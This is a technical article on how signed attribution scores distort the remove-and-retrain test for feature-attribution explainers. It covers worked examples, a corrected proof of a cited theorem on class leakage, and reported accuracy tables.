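# Information leakage when signed attribution scores are tested by occlusion and retraining

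## How the occlusion test works and why retraining was added

A feature attribution method, or explainer, explains a single prediction of a trained machine-learning model. It gives each feature of the input, such as each pixel of a photograph, an attribution score, which is a number for that feature's effect on the model's output. Dozens of explainers exist, and they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a comparison of six explainers on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. There are no true scores to check them against, because nobody knows beforehand what a network relies on.

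Researchers therefore test explainers indirectly. They replace the highest-scored features with a filler value, which is called occlusion, and measure how much the model's accuracy falls. A large fall counts in the explainer's favour. In a widely used version of the test, they retrain the model on the occluded inputs before measuring accuracy. If an explainer's scores can be negative, the features with strongly negative scores are replaced last, and a retrained model may be able to recognise the class from them. A good explainer can then appear worse than a random guess.

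### Attribution scores in a four-pixel classifier

Take a classifier that sorts tiny grey images of handwritten digits into 3s and 8s. It uses only four pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and it computes its score for the class "3" as

2·x₁ + 1·x₂ − 1.5·x₃ + 0·x₄

Pixel 3 sits on the left of the image, where an 8 has a stroke and a 3 has a gap, so light there lowers the score for "3". Suppose the input is a 3 with a stray mark in the gap. The four pixels have brightnesses 1, 0.5, 1 and 1, so the score is 2 + 0.5 − 1.5 + 0 = 1.

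For a model this simple, the attribution scores are the four terms: 2, 0.5, −1.5 and 0. They add up to 1, the difference between the score of this image and the score of an all-black one. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define attribution similarly in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, as a list of contributions, one per feature, relative to a baseline input that represents the absence of the features. For images, the usual baseline is black.

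Scores like these are signed. Pixel 1 raised the output, pixel 3 lowered it, and pixel 4 had no effect. Real networks also produce negative scores. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) applied an explainer to a network's score for the class "9" on an image of a 3. The upper left region, where a 9 would have a stroke closing its loop, got negative scores because the missing stroke counted against "9".

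### The explainers that recur

A deep network has no short list of weights that gives each pixel's contribution, so explainers have to find the contributions another way. The simplest is the raw gradient, which measures how fast the class score would change if one pixel alone became slightly brighter. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) writes it as M_c(x) = ∂S_c(x)/∂x, where S_c is the network's score for class c. In the four-pixel classifier, the gradient is 2, 1, −1.5 and 0 for every image. Gradients are signed, but the sign gives the direction of change in the score, which is not quite the same as evidence for or against the class.

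A gradient can be zero for a feature that matters a great deal. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is the common network operation that turns negative numbers into zero. This function climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the slope is 0, although moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1. Their own explainer, Integrated Gradients, averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and multiplies by the distance travelled:

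IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1, the right answer. Integrated Gradients scores are signed, and they always sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline.

SmoothGrad addresses a different weakness, which Smilkov and colleagues observed. The gradient for one pixel can change sharply between images that look identical to a person. They make many copies of the image, add random noise to each, and average the gradients. Averaging preserves signs, so the original SmoothGrad is signed. Sarpong and Commey, however, define SmoothGrad with an absolute value inside the average, which makes every score positive or zero. They point out that the signed average is the exact gradient of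 a smoothed version of the model, while the average of absolute values is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced Guided Backprop to produce sharper pictures of what units inside a network respond to. The method alters backpropagation, which carries gradients from the output back to the pixels. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at ReLU units whose input was negative. Guided Backprop also blocks it at ReLU units where the signal itself is negative. Pixel scores can still be negative because the final step back to the image runs through the first layer's filters, which have both positive and negative weights.

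The last two explainers are variations on SmoothGrad, and they never give a negative score. Squared SmoothGrad squares the gradient of each noisy copy before averaging. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, describe it as an unpublished variant that was the default in the public SmoothGrad code. VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their mean. If four noisy copies give one pixel the slopes 3, −3, 3 and −3, SmoothGrad gives this pixel 0, while squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad both give it 9. The mean of the squares equals the variance plus the square of the mean, so the two explainers nearly coincide wherever the mean slope is small. Hooker and colleagues found that it is small for many images. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) cites an analysis by Seo and colleagues according to which VarGrad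 is independent of the gradient and captures higher-order derivatives, which describe roughly how the slope changes from place to place.

Noise averaging, squaring and variance can also be applied to other explainers, so VarGrad, for instance, can be used with Integrated Gradients.

### The older test and its flaw

Samek and colleagues gave the occlusion test its early standard form, without any retraining. They divided each image into regions of 9 by 9 pixels, ordered the regions by score with the highest first, and overwrote them one after another with random colours. After each step they recorded the unchanged classifier's output for the class it had originally predicted. Their summary number is the area over the resulting curve:

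AOPC = 1/(L+1) × the sum, for k from 0 to L, of f(original) − f(after k steps), averaged over images

If the output starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.5 and then to 0.2, the drops are 0, 0.4 and 0.7, and the area is 1.1/3, or about 0.37. A steeper fall gives a bigger area. They ran 100 steps, which covers 15.7% of an image, on 5,040 images from each of several collections, and compared every explainer with a random order of removal. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which passes shares of the output score backwards through the network, scored best on every collection.

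The test is easy to run, since it needs only a trained classifier and some test images. Its weakness is that an image with a tenth of its area overwritten does not look like anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that the score might drop because the altered image is unnatural, regardless of how important the missing pixels are. They reported that every empirical test they could think of mixed up errors from the alteration, the model and the explainer, and they turned to axioms instead. A hint of the problem had already appeared in the results of Samek and colleagues. Gradient maps beat the random order, at least at first, on images from the same collection as the classifier's training data. With the same classifier, they did worse than random on a different collection of scenes. Samek and colleagues attributed this to the second collection lying outside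 the classifier's training data.

This kind of mismatch between training and test data is called distribution shift. Hooker and colleagues measured its effect on ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, using ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. The network reached 76.68% accuracy on clean images. When they replaced 90% of the pixels, chosen at random, with the average colour, the network's accuracy without retraining fell to about 0.5%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing. A network trained from scratch on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%.

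Retraining the network on damaged images recovered about 63 of the roughly 76 points lost without retraining, so only the remaining 13 have to be explained by missing information. When removal in a random order already causes a near-total collapse, the test can barely distinguish a good explainer from a bad one, at least at that level of removal.

### Remove and retrain, step by step

The remedy that Hooker and colleagues proposed is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It runs as follows.

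1. Train the model on the clean data and keep it fixed as the model to explain.
2. Compute an attribution score for every pixel of every image, in the training set as well as the test set.
3. Rank the pixels within each image, from the highest score to the lowest.
4. Replace the top t percent of pixels with the channel mean, that is, the average red, green and blue values.
5. Train a new model with the same architecture from random starting weights on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
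6. Repeat with several random seeds and at several levels of t, and do the same for a random ranking.

The lower the accuracy, the better the explainer, and it should be lower than the accuracy after random removal at the same t. Hooker and colleagues used five levels of t from 10% to 90% and trained five networks on each altered dataset. As a further control, they ranked pixels with a Sobel filter, a fixed edge-finding formula that doesn't depend on the model. Including a companion experiment in which they kept the top-ranked pixels and removed the rest, they produced 540 altered datasets from three collections of photographs, which required 2,700 training runs.

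They first tried the idea on artificial data where the right answer is known. Each example had 16 features, built as

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

with the label depending only on whether z is positive. The vector a is zero except in its first four places, so only four features contain any trace of z. The noise η, on the other hand, runs through all sixteen. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and then removed features in the worst possible order, the twelve useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking had been a good one. One can see why from the formula. The fitted model uses the twelve "useless" features to subtract the noise η from the other four, and when they turn into constants the subtraction goes wrong. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features had gone and the informative ones began to disappear, which is the correct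 verdict on such a ranking.

Besides requiring more computation, retraining means that the network that supplies the final accuracy is not the network that the explainer was applied to. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the result is still informative. If accuracy drops well below the random line, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model. If accuracy does not drop, the pixels may have been useless, or the same information may be present elsewhere in the image. Perhaps they should have worried more about the second possibility. They expected redundancy to show up as a sudden fall in accuracy at some level of t, once the last copy of the information is gone, and their artificial data did behave this way. Photographs may not, because neighbouring pixels resemble one another and information thins out gradually.

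Researchers still use this procedure. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used ROAR to compare their new explainer with its rivals on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They replaced the removed pixels with mean values and retrained the model from random weights. With half the pixels removed according to their explainer's ranking, accuracy was about 30%, lower than with any competitor's ranking. They took this as evidence that their explainer identifies the discriminative pixels most accurately.

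### What the first large run found

The table gives the test accuracies that Hooker and colleagues obtained on ImageNet after retraining, in percent. On clean images the figure is 76.68.

| Order of removal | Negative scores possible? | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 72.65 | 69.13 | 63.53 |
| Sobel edge filter | no | 72.89 | 71.61 | 65.94 |
| Raw gradient | yes | 72.94 | 70.97 | 66.75 |
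| Integrated Gradients | yes | 73.17 | 72.03 | 68.20 |
| Guided Backprop | yes | 72.29 | 71.18 | 70.38 |
| Squared SmoothGrad on gradients | no | 69.35 | 41.55 | 11.09 |
| VarGrad on gradients | no | 69.24 | 39.23 | 10.41 |

Removing 90% of the pixels in the order given by Guided Backprop lowered the network's accuracy by about 6 points, compared with 13 points when the pixels were removed at random. Integrated Gradients and the raw gradient also lowered accuracy less than random removal did. Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad, which are built from the same gradients, lowered it to around 11%.

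The other two datasets showed the same pattern, in places more strongly. On Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs, accuracy was 66.65% on clean images and 38.12% after random removal of 90% of the pixels. When ordinary signed SmoothGrad set the removal order, accuracy was 65.02%. The remaining 10% of pixels, which SmoothGrad had ranked lowest, were enough to tell the birds apart almost as well as the whole photograph. With VarGrad on the same gradients, accuracy fell to 9.23%. With Guided Backprop, accuracy on Birdsnap rose from 55.47% to 59.76% even as the share of removed pixels grew from 50% to 90%.

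Hooker and colleagues concluded that the commonly used explainers were no better than a random assignment of importance, and that squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad were a real advance. They left open why these two did so well, noting only that the two tend to remove whole objects while the others remove pixels scattered over the image. They also found that squaring a single gradient map, without any noise averaging, made it only slightly better than random, so losing the sign cannot fully explain the gain.

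Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) dispute the verdict on the signed explainers in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*. When they repeated the test on three smaller image collections, raw gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients again did worse than random with 90% of pixels removed. They consider this result misleading because it conflicts with the theory behind the explainers. That argument is weaker than it may seem, because an explainer can satisfy attractive axioms, as Integrated Gradients does, and still rank pixels badly in practice. Kim and colleagues observe that the axioms constrain the form of the attribution rule, and that whether the resulting scores are faithful to the model is an empirical question.

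The results themselves give a better reason for suspicion. A ranking unrelated to the image's class should score close to the random line. To score well above it repeatedly, on several datasets, a ranking has to leave behind pixels that are more useful than average. The signed scores therefore seem to have contained information about where the class evidence was, and this made them do worse on the test. This inference needs some caution, because the Sobel filter also ends up above the random line with 90% of pixels removed, even though it has no negative scores and doesn't use the model. The raw gradient is less than one point above Sobel. The location of the removed pixels evidently affects the result too. However, Sobel doesn't explain SmoothGrad's result on Birdsnap, where accuracy was 65.02% with SmoothGrad and 44.33% with Sobel.

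### Measuring what is left

Cai and colleagues define "more useful than average" using mutual information, a quantity from information theory. It is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, measured in bits. If 3s and 8s are equally common in the earlier example, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the class before anyone looks at the image, as with a coin toss. If pixel 3 is lit in every 8 and dark in every 3, looking at it removes all the uncertainty, so the mutual information between pixel 3 and the class is 1 bit. If it is lit in three quarters of the 8s and one quarter of the 3s, 0.81 bits of uncertainty remain, and the mutual information is 0.19 bits. If it is lit equally often in both, the mutual information is 0.

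Information from several pixels does not simply add up. Suppose pixel 3 perfectly indicates the class and a neighbouring pixel always has the same brightness. Each has 1 bit of information about the class, but the pair still has only 1 bit, so removing one loses no information. This redundancy probably explains why a network can reach 63.53% accuracy on photographs with nine tenths of their pixels missing.

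Cai and colleagues write I(N; y) for the mutual information between the full set of features N and the label y. ROAR is based on the expectation that removing S, the set of features a good explainer ranks highest, reduces this information from a large amount to nearly zero for the remaining features N∖S. Residual information is the information that remains and is available to a model trained on the altered images. High accuracy after retraining proves that a lot remains. Low accuracy is weaker evidence of its absence, since a different network or a longer training run might extract more. Even the 11.09% accuracy left by squared SmoothGrad is about a hundred times better than guessing among 1,000 categories.

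High residual information may mean that the explainer missed the important pixels, or that it found them but ranked some of them last. In the four-pixel classifier, removing pixels from the highest signed score to the lowest takes out pixel 1, then pixel 2, then the irrelevant pixel 4. Pixel 3, which is lit in the 8s and dark in the 3s, remains until last.

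## How negatively scored features reveal the class after retraining

Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, and an explainer gives 300 of them positive scores, 400 scores close to zero and 300 negative scores. Removing 90% of the pixels, highest scores first, takes out the 300 positive ones, then the 400 that hardly matter, then the 200 with the mildest negative scores. The remaining 100 pixels have the most negative scores in the image, so according to the explainer they are among the pixels that affected the output most.

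With signed scores, the lowest-ranked 10% of pixels in a ROAR result are those with the most negative scores. The irrelevant pixels sit in the middle of the ranking and have been removed well before the 90% level. This is easy to miss because "lowest-ranked" sounds like "irrelevant", which is what it means when scores cannot be negative.

The same arithmetic suggests that any harm should grow with the amount of removal, because the strongly negative pixels are a small part of what remains at 10% removal and all of what remains at 90%. The ImageNet results of Hooker and colleagues fit this pattern. With Integrated Gradients, accuracy was above the random line by about half a point at 10% removal, 2.9 points at 50% and 4.7 points at 90%. Although raw gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop work quite differently, their ImageNet accuracies at 90% removal were all within 3.6 points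 of one another, possibly because of a shared cause.

The remaining pixels count against the correct class, so they mislead the original network. They can still help a retrained network, because it starts from random weights and learns afresh which class each pixel goes with.

### A three-class example

Take images that can contain three shapes, u, v and w. Images of class A contain u and w, images of class B contain u and v, and images of class C contain v and w. A network computes a logit, or raw class score, for each class:

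- u adds 3 to A's logit and 1 to B's.
- v adds 3 to B's logit and 1 to C's.
- w adds 3 to C's logit and 1 to A's.

An image of class A therefore has logits of 4 for A, 1 for B and 3 for C. Networks usually turn logits into probabilities with softmax, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. The probability of A is e⁴/(e⁴ + e¹ + e³), or 0.71. The network classifies all clean images correctly.

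A simple way to score a shape is to remove it and measure how much the probability of the correct class falls. Without u, the logits are 1, 0 and 3, and the probability of A drops from 0.71 to 0.11, so u scores +0.59. Without w, the logits are 3, 1 and 0, and the probability rises to 0.84, so w scores −0.14. The shape v is absent from A images and scores 0. The other two classes work the same way.

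| Class | Shapes present | Score of u | Score of v | Score of w | Left after highest-first removal of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | u, w | +0.59 | 0 | −0.14 | w |
| B | u, v | −0.14 | +0.59 | 0 | u |
| C | v, w | 0 | −0.14 | +0.59 | v |

After occlusion, every A image contains only w, every B image only u and every C image only v. A network retrained on these images can learn which feature goes with which class and reach 100% accuracy.

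If two of the three positions are removed at random instead, and a removed shape looks the same as an absent one, the remaining position contains a shape two times out of three. That shape fits two classes equally well, so the network is right half the time. Otherwise the image is empty and the network is right a third of the time. Its overall accuracy is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3, or 44%.

The scores in this example are exact, since each is the actual change in the network's output. Yet they fail badly on the standard reading of ROAR, which Sarpong and Commey still give in 2026, because removing features at random lowers accuracy to 44%, while removing them by score doesn't lower it at all.

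The same ranking gets the best possible result on the older test, which involves no retraining, and the worst possible result with retraining. The original network classifies a lone w as C, a lone u as A and a lone v as B, all of which are wrong. Its accuracy is therefore 0% after highest-first removal, compared with 44% after random removal if it guesses on empty images.

Useless features and redundancy, the two explanations Hooker and colleagues offered for accuracy that does not drop, do not fit this case. The shape u was the most important one in an A image, and no other single shape could have replaced it on clean data. Telling three equally common classes apart takes 1.58 bits, and the presence or absence of w provides only 0.92. After the removal, the one visible shape provides all 1.58 bits.

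The extra information comes from the removal, because what is removed depends on the class. On clean data, w appears in both A and C. It has the highest score in C images, so it is removed first there, but it has the lowest score in A images, so it stays and is now visible only in A. The information w gives on the narrower question of whether an image belongs to A rises from 0.25 bits to 0.92 bits, which is all the uncertainty in that question.

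### Secondary evidence

Cai and colleagues call this distortion the Sign issue and present it as one case of a broader problem with ROAR, which in their view implicitly tests whether the explainer has identified all the features relevant to the task. An explainer describes a single trained network, which may not use everything in the data. An underfitted network, for instance, ignores some useful features. A correct explanation of that network gives these features low scores, so they remain after the removal, and the retrained network may learn to use them. Redundant features can remain in a similar way, which matters when choosing how much of the model to retrain.

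These sources of residual information are probably not equally harmful. Cai and colleagues formalise ROAR's expectation as information falling to nearly zero, but in practice researchers compare the result with random removal, which also leaves much of the information in place. If a network overlooked some features, a good explainer of that network may end up close to the random-removal line. The overlooked features alone seem unlikely to push it above the line, because removal still takes out the features the network used. Sign leakage can push it above, as in the three-class example.

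To describe which features leak, Cai and colleagues define primary and secondary evidence. Two separate sets of features, S₁ and S₂, are the primary and secondary evidence for a class y if

I(S₁; y) > I(S₂; y) ≫ 0 and I(S₂; y\*) > I(S₂; y)

for some other class y\*. In words, S₂ is clearly informative about y, though less so than S₁, and it is more informative about y\* than about y. A vertical stroke in a handwritten digit is a plausible example. It is the main evidence for a 1, and many 7s have one too. In an image of a 7, it may get a negative score because it makes the network lean towards 1. Highest-first removal then deletes the stroke from the 1s and leaves it in the 7s.

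The definition concerns only the data, not the scores. Cai and colleagues write that greater usefulness for y\* "can lead to" negative scores. Their caution is appropriate, because the sign also depends on the network's learned weights. The three-class example doesn't strictly meet the definition, since w has the same amount of information about A and C (0.25 bits each). Its score in A images is negative because the network gives it more weight for C. So a feature can leak the class without formally being secondary evidence.

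### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 of Cai and colleagues states that highest-first removal increases the information that secondary evidence contains about y:

Ĩ(S₂; y) > I(S₂; y) ≫ 0

where the tilde marks quantities after the removal. For an illustration, take ten equally common classes and a feature that occurs in 40% of the images of y, in 80% of the images of y\* and nowhere else. Before the removal, a third of the images with the feature belong to y, and the feature contains 0.043 bits of information about whether an image is in y. Highest-first removal deletes it from y\* and leaves it in y. Every image that still has it now belongs to y, and the information rises to 0.145 bits.

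Cai and colleagues prove the theorem for a feature that is either present or absent and that only two classes share. Three numbers describe the situation:

- γ is the share of all images that belong to y.
- p is the share of all images that contain the feature.
- α is the share of the images with the feature that belong to y.

The illustration uses γ = 0.1, p = 0.12 and α = 1/3. The proof is more compact than the original when written with the function h(a) = −a·log₂ a − (1−a)·log₂(1−a), the uncertainty, in bits, of a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability a.

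1. Removing features does not change any labels, so the uncertainty about y before anyone looks at the feature stays the same. It is enough to show that less uncertainty remains after looking.
2. Before the removal, the remaining uncertainty is p·h(α) for the images with the feature, plus (1−p)·h((γ−αp)/(1−p)) for the images without it.
3. The removal leaves the feature in place throughout y and deletes it throughout y\*. The share of images with the feature drops from p to αp, and all of these belong to y, so they have no uncertainty left.
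4. The images without the feature now make up a share of 1−αp, and their remaining uncertainty is (1−αp)·h((γ−αp)/(1−αp)).
5. The information gained is therefore p·h(α), the uncertainty that disappears among images with the feature, minus the increase in uncertainty among images without it.

Cai and colleagues then replace that increase with a first-order approximation, which treats a curve as a straight line over a short distance, and get (1−α)·p·log((1−p)/(1−γ)). They also assume that p is larger than γ, on the grounds that the feature occurs in more than one class. The logarithm is then negative, so the supposed increase is a decrease. Both parts of the result therefore support the theorem, which completes the proof.

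### Where the proof fails, and when the result holds

The approximation gets the sign of the increase wrong. When the images of y\* lose the feature, they join the group of images that never had it. Adding images to a group can't reduce its total uncertainty, so the exact increase is never negative. The error hardly matters in the ten-class illustration, where the exact increase is 0.008 bits and the approximation gives −0.003, because the other part of the result is much larger, at 0.110.

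The approximation can get the direction of the change wrong when y\* makes up a large part of the data. Take three equally common classes and a feature that occurs in 10% of y, in all of y\* and never in the third class. The feature is slightly more common than each class (p is 0.37 and γ is 0.33), so the assumption of the proof holds, and it is far more informative about y\* than about y. The removal should add 0.19 bits of information about y according to the approximation, but the exact calculation shows a fall from 0.125 bits to 0.055.

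This happens because the absence of a feature can also be informative. Before the removal, only one in eleven images with this feature is in y, so an image that has it is very probably not in y. Deleting the feature from y\* removes that clue. Any image that still has the feature must then be in y, but only a tenth of the images in y have it.

The theorem is therefore false in general, but it holds if, before removal, the feature is at least as common in y as in all the other classes taken together. For a fixed frequency in y, the feature contains no information about y when its frequency in the other classes is the same, and the information grows as that frequency falls further below the frequency in y. Highest-first removal only lowers the frequency in the other classes, so under this condition the information must rise. If the feature was less common in y, the information first shrinks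 to zero and then grows again, and the net change depends on the actual frequencies.

In the ten-class illustration the frequencies are 40% and 8.9%, so the condition is met. In the three-class counterexample they are 10% and 50%, so it is not. The condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary, because the information in the counterexample would rise if the feature occurred in at least 16% of y and everything else stayed the same. The condition does not depend on whether the feature is more common than the class, which the original proof relies on.

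The condition is easy to meet with many classes, because a feature that is common in one other class is still rare across the rest of the data. If only two of ten equally common classes share a feature, a frequency of 11.1% in y is always enough, and with a thousand classes about 0.1% is enough. Failures of the theorem are therefore mainly a concern for tasks with few classes. With only two classes, the definition of secondary evidence doesn't apply, because information about y is also information about y\*.

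Sign leakage can also distort the test without increasing the information. ROAR compares highest-first removal with random removal, so the leak distorts the result whenever highest-first removal leaves more information than random removal does. The table shows this for the two examples above and for pixel 3 of the four-pixel classifier, in the version where the pixel is lit in a quarter of the 3s and three quarters of the 8s. The figures assume that the feature always survives highest-first removal in y and never in y\*, and that a removed feature looks like an absent one.

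| Feature | Information about y on clean data | After highest-first removal | After random removal of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten classes: in 40% of y, 80% of y\* | 0.043 bits | 0.145 bits | 0.004 bits |
| Three classes: in 10% of y, all of y\* | 0.125 bits | 0.055 bits | 0.009 bits |
| Pixel 3: lit in 25% of the 3s, 75% of the 8s | 0.189 bits | 0.138 bits | 0.010 bits |

In the three-class case, the information falls, contrary to the theorem. It also falls for pixel 3, but the theorem doesn't cover that case because the classifier has only two classes. In all three cases, the feature is still many times as informative as it would be after random removal, so the mechanism that Cai and colleagues describe still operates despite the gap in their proof.

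The assumption that a feature either survives completely or is removed completely is an idealisation. In photographs, the same feature will have a strongly negative score in some images of class y and a mildly negative score in others, and it will usually cover many pixels with different scores. Cai and colleagues extend the argument to features shared by more than two classes by grouping the classes according to the sign of the feature's score. A feature that survives in several classes then identifies the group, and the network must use other evidence to tell the classes in it apart.

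### Earlier warnings about retraining

Cai and colleagues relate their theorem to an "information swapping" issue that, they say, Lundberg and colleagues raised in 2020 for binary classification, and they say their own work generalises it. Lundberg and colleagues' paper, *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*, introduced an explainer for models built from decision trees and compared it with others on 15 measures. It left out measures based on retraining because these can mislead when "retrained models can swap dependence among correlated input features". This passage is narrower than Cai and colleagues suggest, and mentions neither negative scores nor binary classification.

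Lundberg and colleagues deserve credit for an early warning about retraining, but the problem they describe is closer to redundancy than to sign leakage. Suppose a medical record contains two blood pressure readings that are nearly always the same, and a model uses only the first. An explainer correctly ranks the first reading highest, the evaluator removes it, and the retrained model uses the second one instead. Accuracy stays high because the clean data already contained a substitute. In the three-class example there was no substitute, and the removal itself created the clue. Both effects make a good explainer look bad, but only sign leakage can make the remaining inputs more informative than they were before the removal.

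*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) presents a thought experiment about a network that sorts sentences from film reviews into positive and negative. The word "and" is somewhat more common in positive sentences, so guessing from this word alone would be right 60% of the time. An explainer therefore ranks "and" as important in positive sentences, but perhaps not in negative ones. If the evaluator deletes every "and" from the positive sentences only, any sentence that still contains "and" must be negative.

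If "and" occurs in 60% of positive and 40% of negative sentences, the word contains 0.03 bits of information about the class. After the deletion, it occurs in no positive sentences and still in 40% of negative ones, so it contains 0.24 bits, and a guess of the class based on the word alone is right 70% of the time.

In this example, the class can leak even if no score is negative, because "and" only has to rank high in one class and lower in the other. The problem is therefore broader than the name "Sign issue" implies. Signed scores are an extreme case because they can rank the same feature at the very top in one class and at the very bottom in another.

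*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* uses a version of ROAR that recomputes the scores after every round of removal and retraining, which in principle limits the leak. Once "and" has become a sure sign of a negative sentence, a faithful explainer should rank it high in those sentences, and the next round removes it. The paper says this may not happen in practice, since explainers are not fully faithful and "and" may not be the top-ranked word in every sentence.

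It also points out that a rise in accuracy as the evaluator removes more pixels is a symptom of leakage. Guided Backprop showed this in Hooker and colleagues' tests on bird photographs, where accuracy rose by about four points between 50% and 90% removal. Removal can make more information available when the ranking of pixels differs from class to class, but not when the evaluator removes the same pixels from every image.

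### The measured accuracies

Experiments by Cai and colleagues show how strong the effect may be on real images. They used a different type of network for each of three ten-class datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (somewhat larger photographs). They removed 90% of the pixels, highest scores first, and retrained from random weights with the original training settings. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over five repetitions.

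| Dataset | Clean images | Random removal | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.04 | 78.62 | 88.93 | 89.30 | 97.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.43 | 63.34 | 74.05 | 84.16 | 79.54 |
| STL-10 | 80.91 | 60.19 | 62.16 | 65.85 | 60.66 |

On MNIST, a model retrained on only the 10% of pixels that Integrated Gradients ranks lowest reaches 97% accuracy, two points less than with the whole image. On CIFAR-10, accuracy with SmoothGrad is almost 21 points above the random baseline. The effect is much weaker on STL-10, where Integrated Gradients is only half a point above random. That difference is smaller than the variation between repetitions of the random condition, so the claim that all three explainers do worse than random is uncertain for that dataset.

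Cai and colleagues point to the unstable ranking of the explainers as a further sign of distortion. Integrated Gradients comes last on MNIST and first on STL-10. For theoretical reasons, they expect Integrated Gradients to be the best of the three and raw gradients the worst, but on MNIST the test gives the reverse order. This reversal would make sense if better scores leak more. However, that evidence depends on the theoretical expectation being right, and the ranking could also change because different explainers suit different networks.

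The extreme MNIST result probably occurs because Integrated Gradients, with the usual black baseline, gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, and most of a digit image is black. Highest-first removal therefore deletes the positively scored parts of the digit, then the background, and reaches the negatively scored parts only when little else is left. Raw gradients can give black pixels strongly negative scores, so part of what survives is empty background.

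SmoothGrad did worse than the raw gradient on all three datasets, even though another bias of ROAR should favour it. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, altered finished attribution maps without using the model or the data. Such changes can't add information about the model, yet they often improved the ROAR result, which Song and colleagues attribute to a bias towards spatially blurry masks. SmoothGrad is meant to make gradient maps less noisy, so one would expect this bias to help it. Perhaps it did worse because averaging makes the signs more consistent from image to image, and the surviving pixels more reliable as clues to the class.

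Sign leakage may not account for the whole gap above the random line. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) proposes that raw gradients do poorly because of feature leakage, in which the gradient for one image also highlights places where other images have their informative features. If this is right, the low scores partly reflect a real weakness of raw gradients. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that the positions of the removed pixels can also reveal the class, whatever the remaining pixels contain. The table cannot separate these effects because it includes only one removal order for each explainer.

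The altered images support this more directly. Cai and colleagues show several images from which they removed pixels in order, starting with those that Integrated Gradients scored highest. In one, the remaining pixels of a 7 form a 1, and in another, those of a 9 form a 4. The original network would presumably misclassify both. A retrained network can learn to classify this kind of 1 as a 7, provided that real 1s have lost their own strokes. In the photographs, too, many of the negatively scored pixels lie on the object itself. This seems odd when the network recognises the object correctly. Cai and colleagues attribute it partly to the softmax step, which can give a feature a negative score even though it raises the logit of the correct class.

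## Choosing which output and which class the scores explain

A classifier with ten classes computes ten logits and ten probabilities for every image. Before removing any pixels, an evaluator has to choose which of these twenty numbers the scores should explain. This choice affects which pixels get negative scores, and therefore which pixels a retrained network can still learn from.

### Features that raise the logit and lower the probability

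Suppose a network gives an image logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes. Adding a feature to the image raises the first logit by 0.5 and the second by 1. Although the first logit rises, the probability of the first class falls from e²/(e² + e¹ + e⁰), or 0.665, to e^2.5/(e^2.5 + e² + e⁰), or 0.592, because the second logit rises more.

Cai and colleagues call such a feature a weak positive contributor. If ξ_y is the amount that a feature adds to the logit of class y, the feature is a weak positive contributor to y when

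1 < exp(ξ_y) < E[exp(ξ_y\*)]

E is an average over the other classes y\*, weighted by their probabilities without the feature. The left inequality means that the feature raises the logit of y. The right one means that it raises the competing classes more, as measured by E. In the example, the two competing classes have weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so E is 0.73·e¹ + 0.27·e⁰, or 2.26. Since exp(0.5) is 1.65, both inequalities hold. The feature would have to add more than 0.81 to the first class's logit to raise that class's probability.

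Theorem 2 of Cai and colleagues states that a weak positive contributor always has a negative attribution score for the probability. The proof is short if one works with odds:

1. Let w_k be e to the power of class k's logit without the feature. The odds of y against all other classes are w_y divided by the sum of the other w_k.
2. The feature multiplies each w_k by exp(ξ_k).
3. The odds of y therefore fall exactly when exp(ξ_y) is smaller than the sum of w_k·exp(ξ_k) over the other classes, divided by the sum of their w_k.
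4. That quotient is the weighted average in the definition, and when the odds of y fall, so does its probability.

*ECSEL* (2026), which introduces a classifier built from readable equations, derives a similar rule for gradients. A small proportional change in a feature raises a class's probability only if its effect on that class's logit exceeds the probability-weighted average of its effects on all the logits.

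The theorem is about the network's true behaviour, so even a perfect explainer would give these features negative scores. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of explainers, describes a photograph of a passenger car and a locomotive. Both get positive scores for the class "passenger car" when the explainer is applied to the raw class score, but the locomotive's score turns negative when the explainer is applied to a quantity that compares the class with its competitors.

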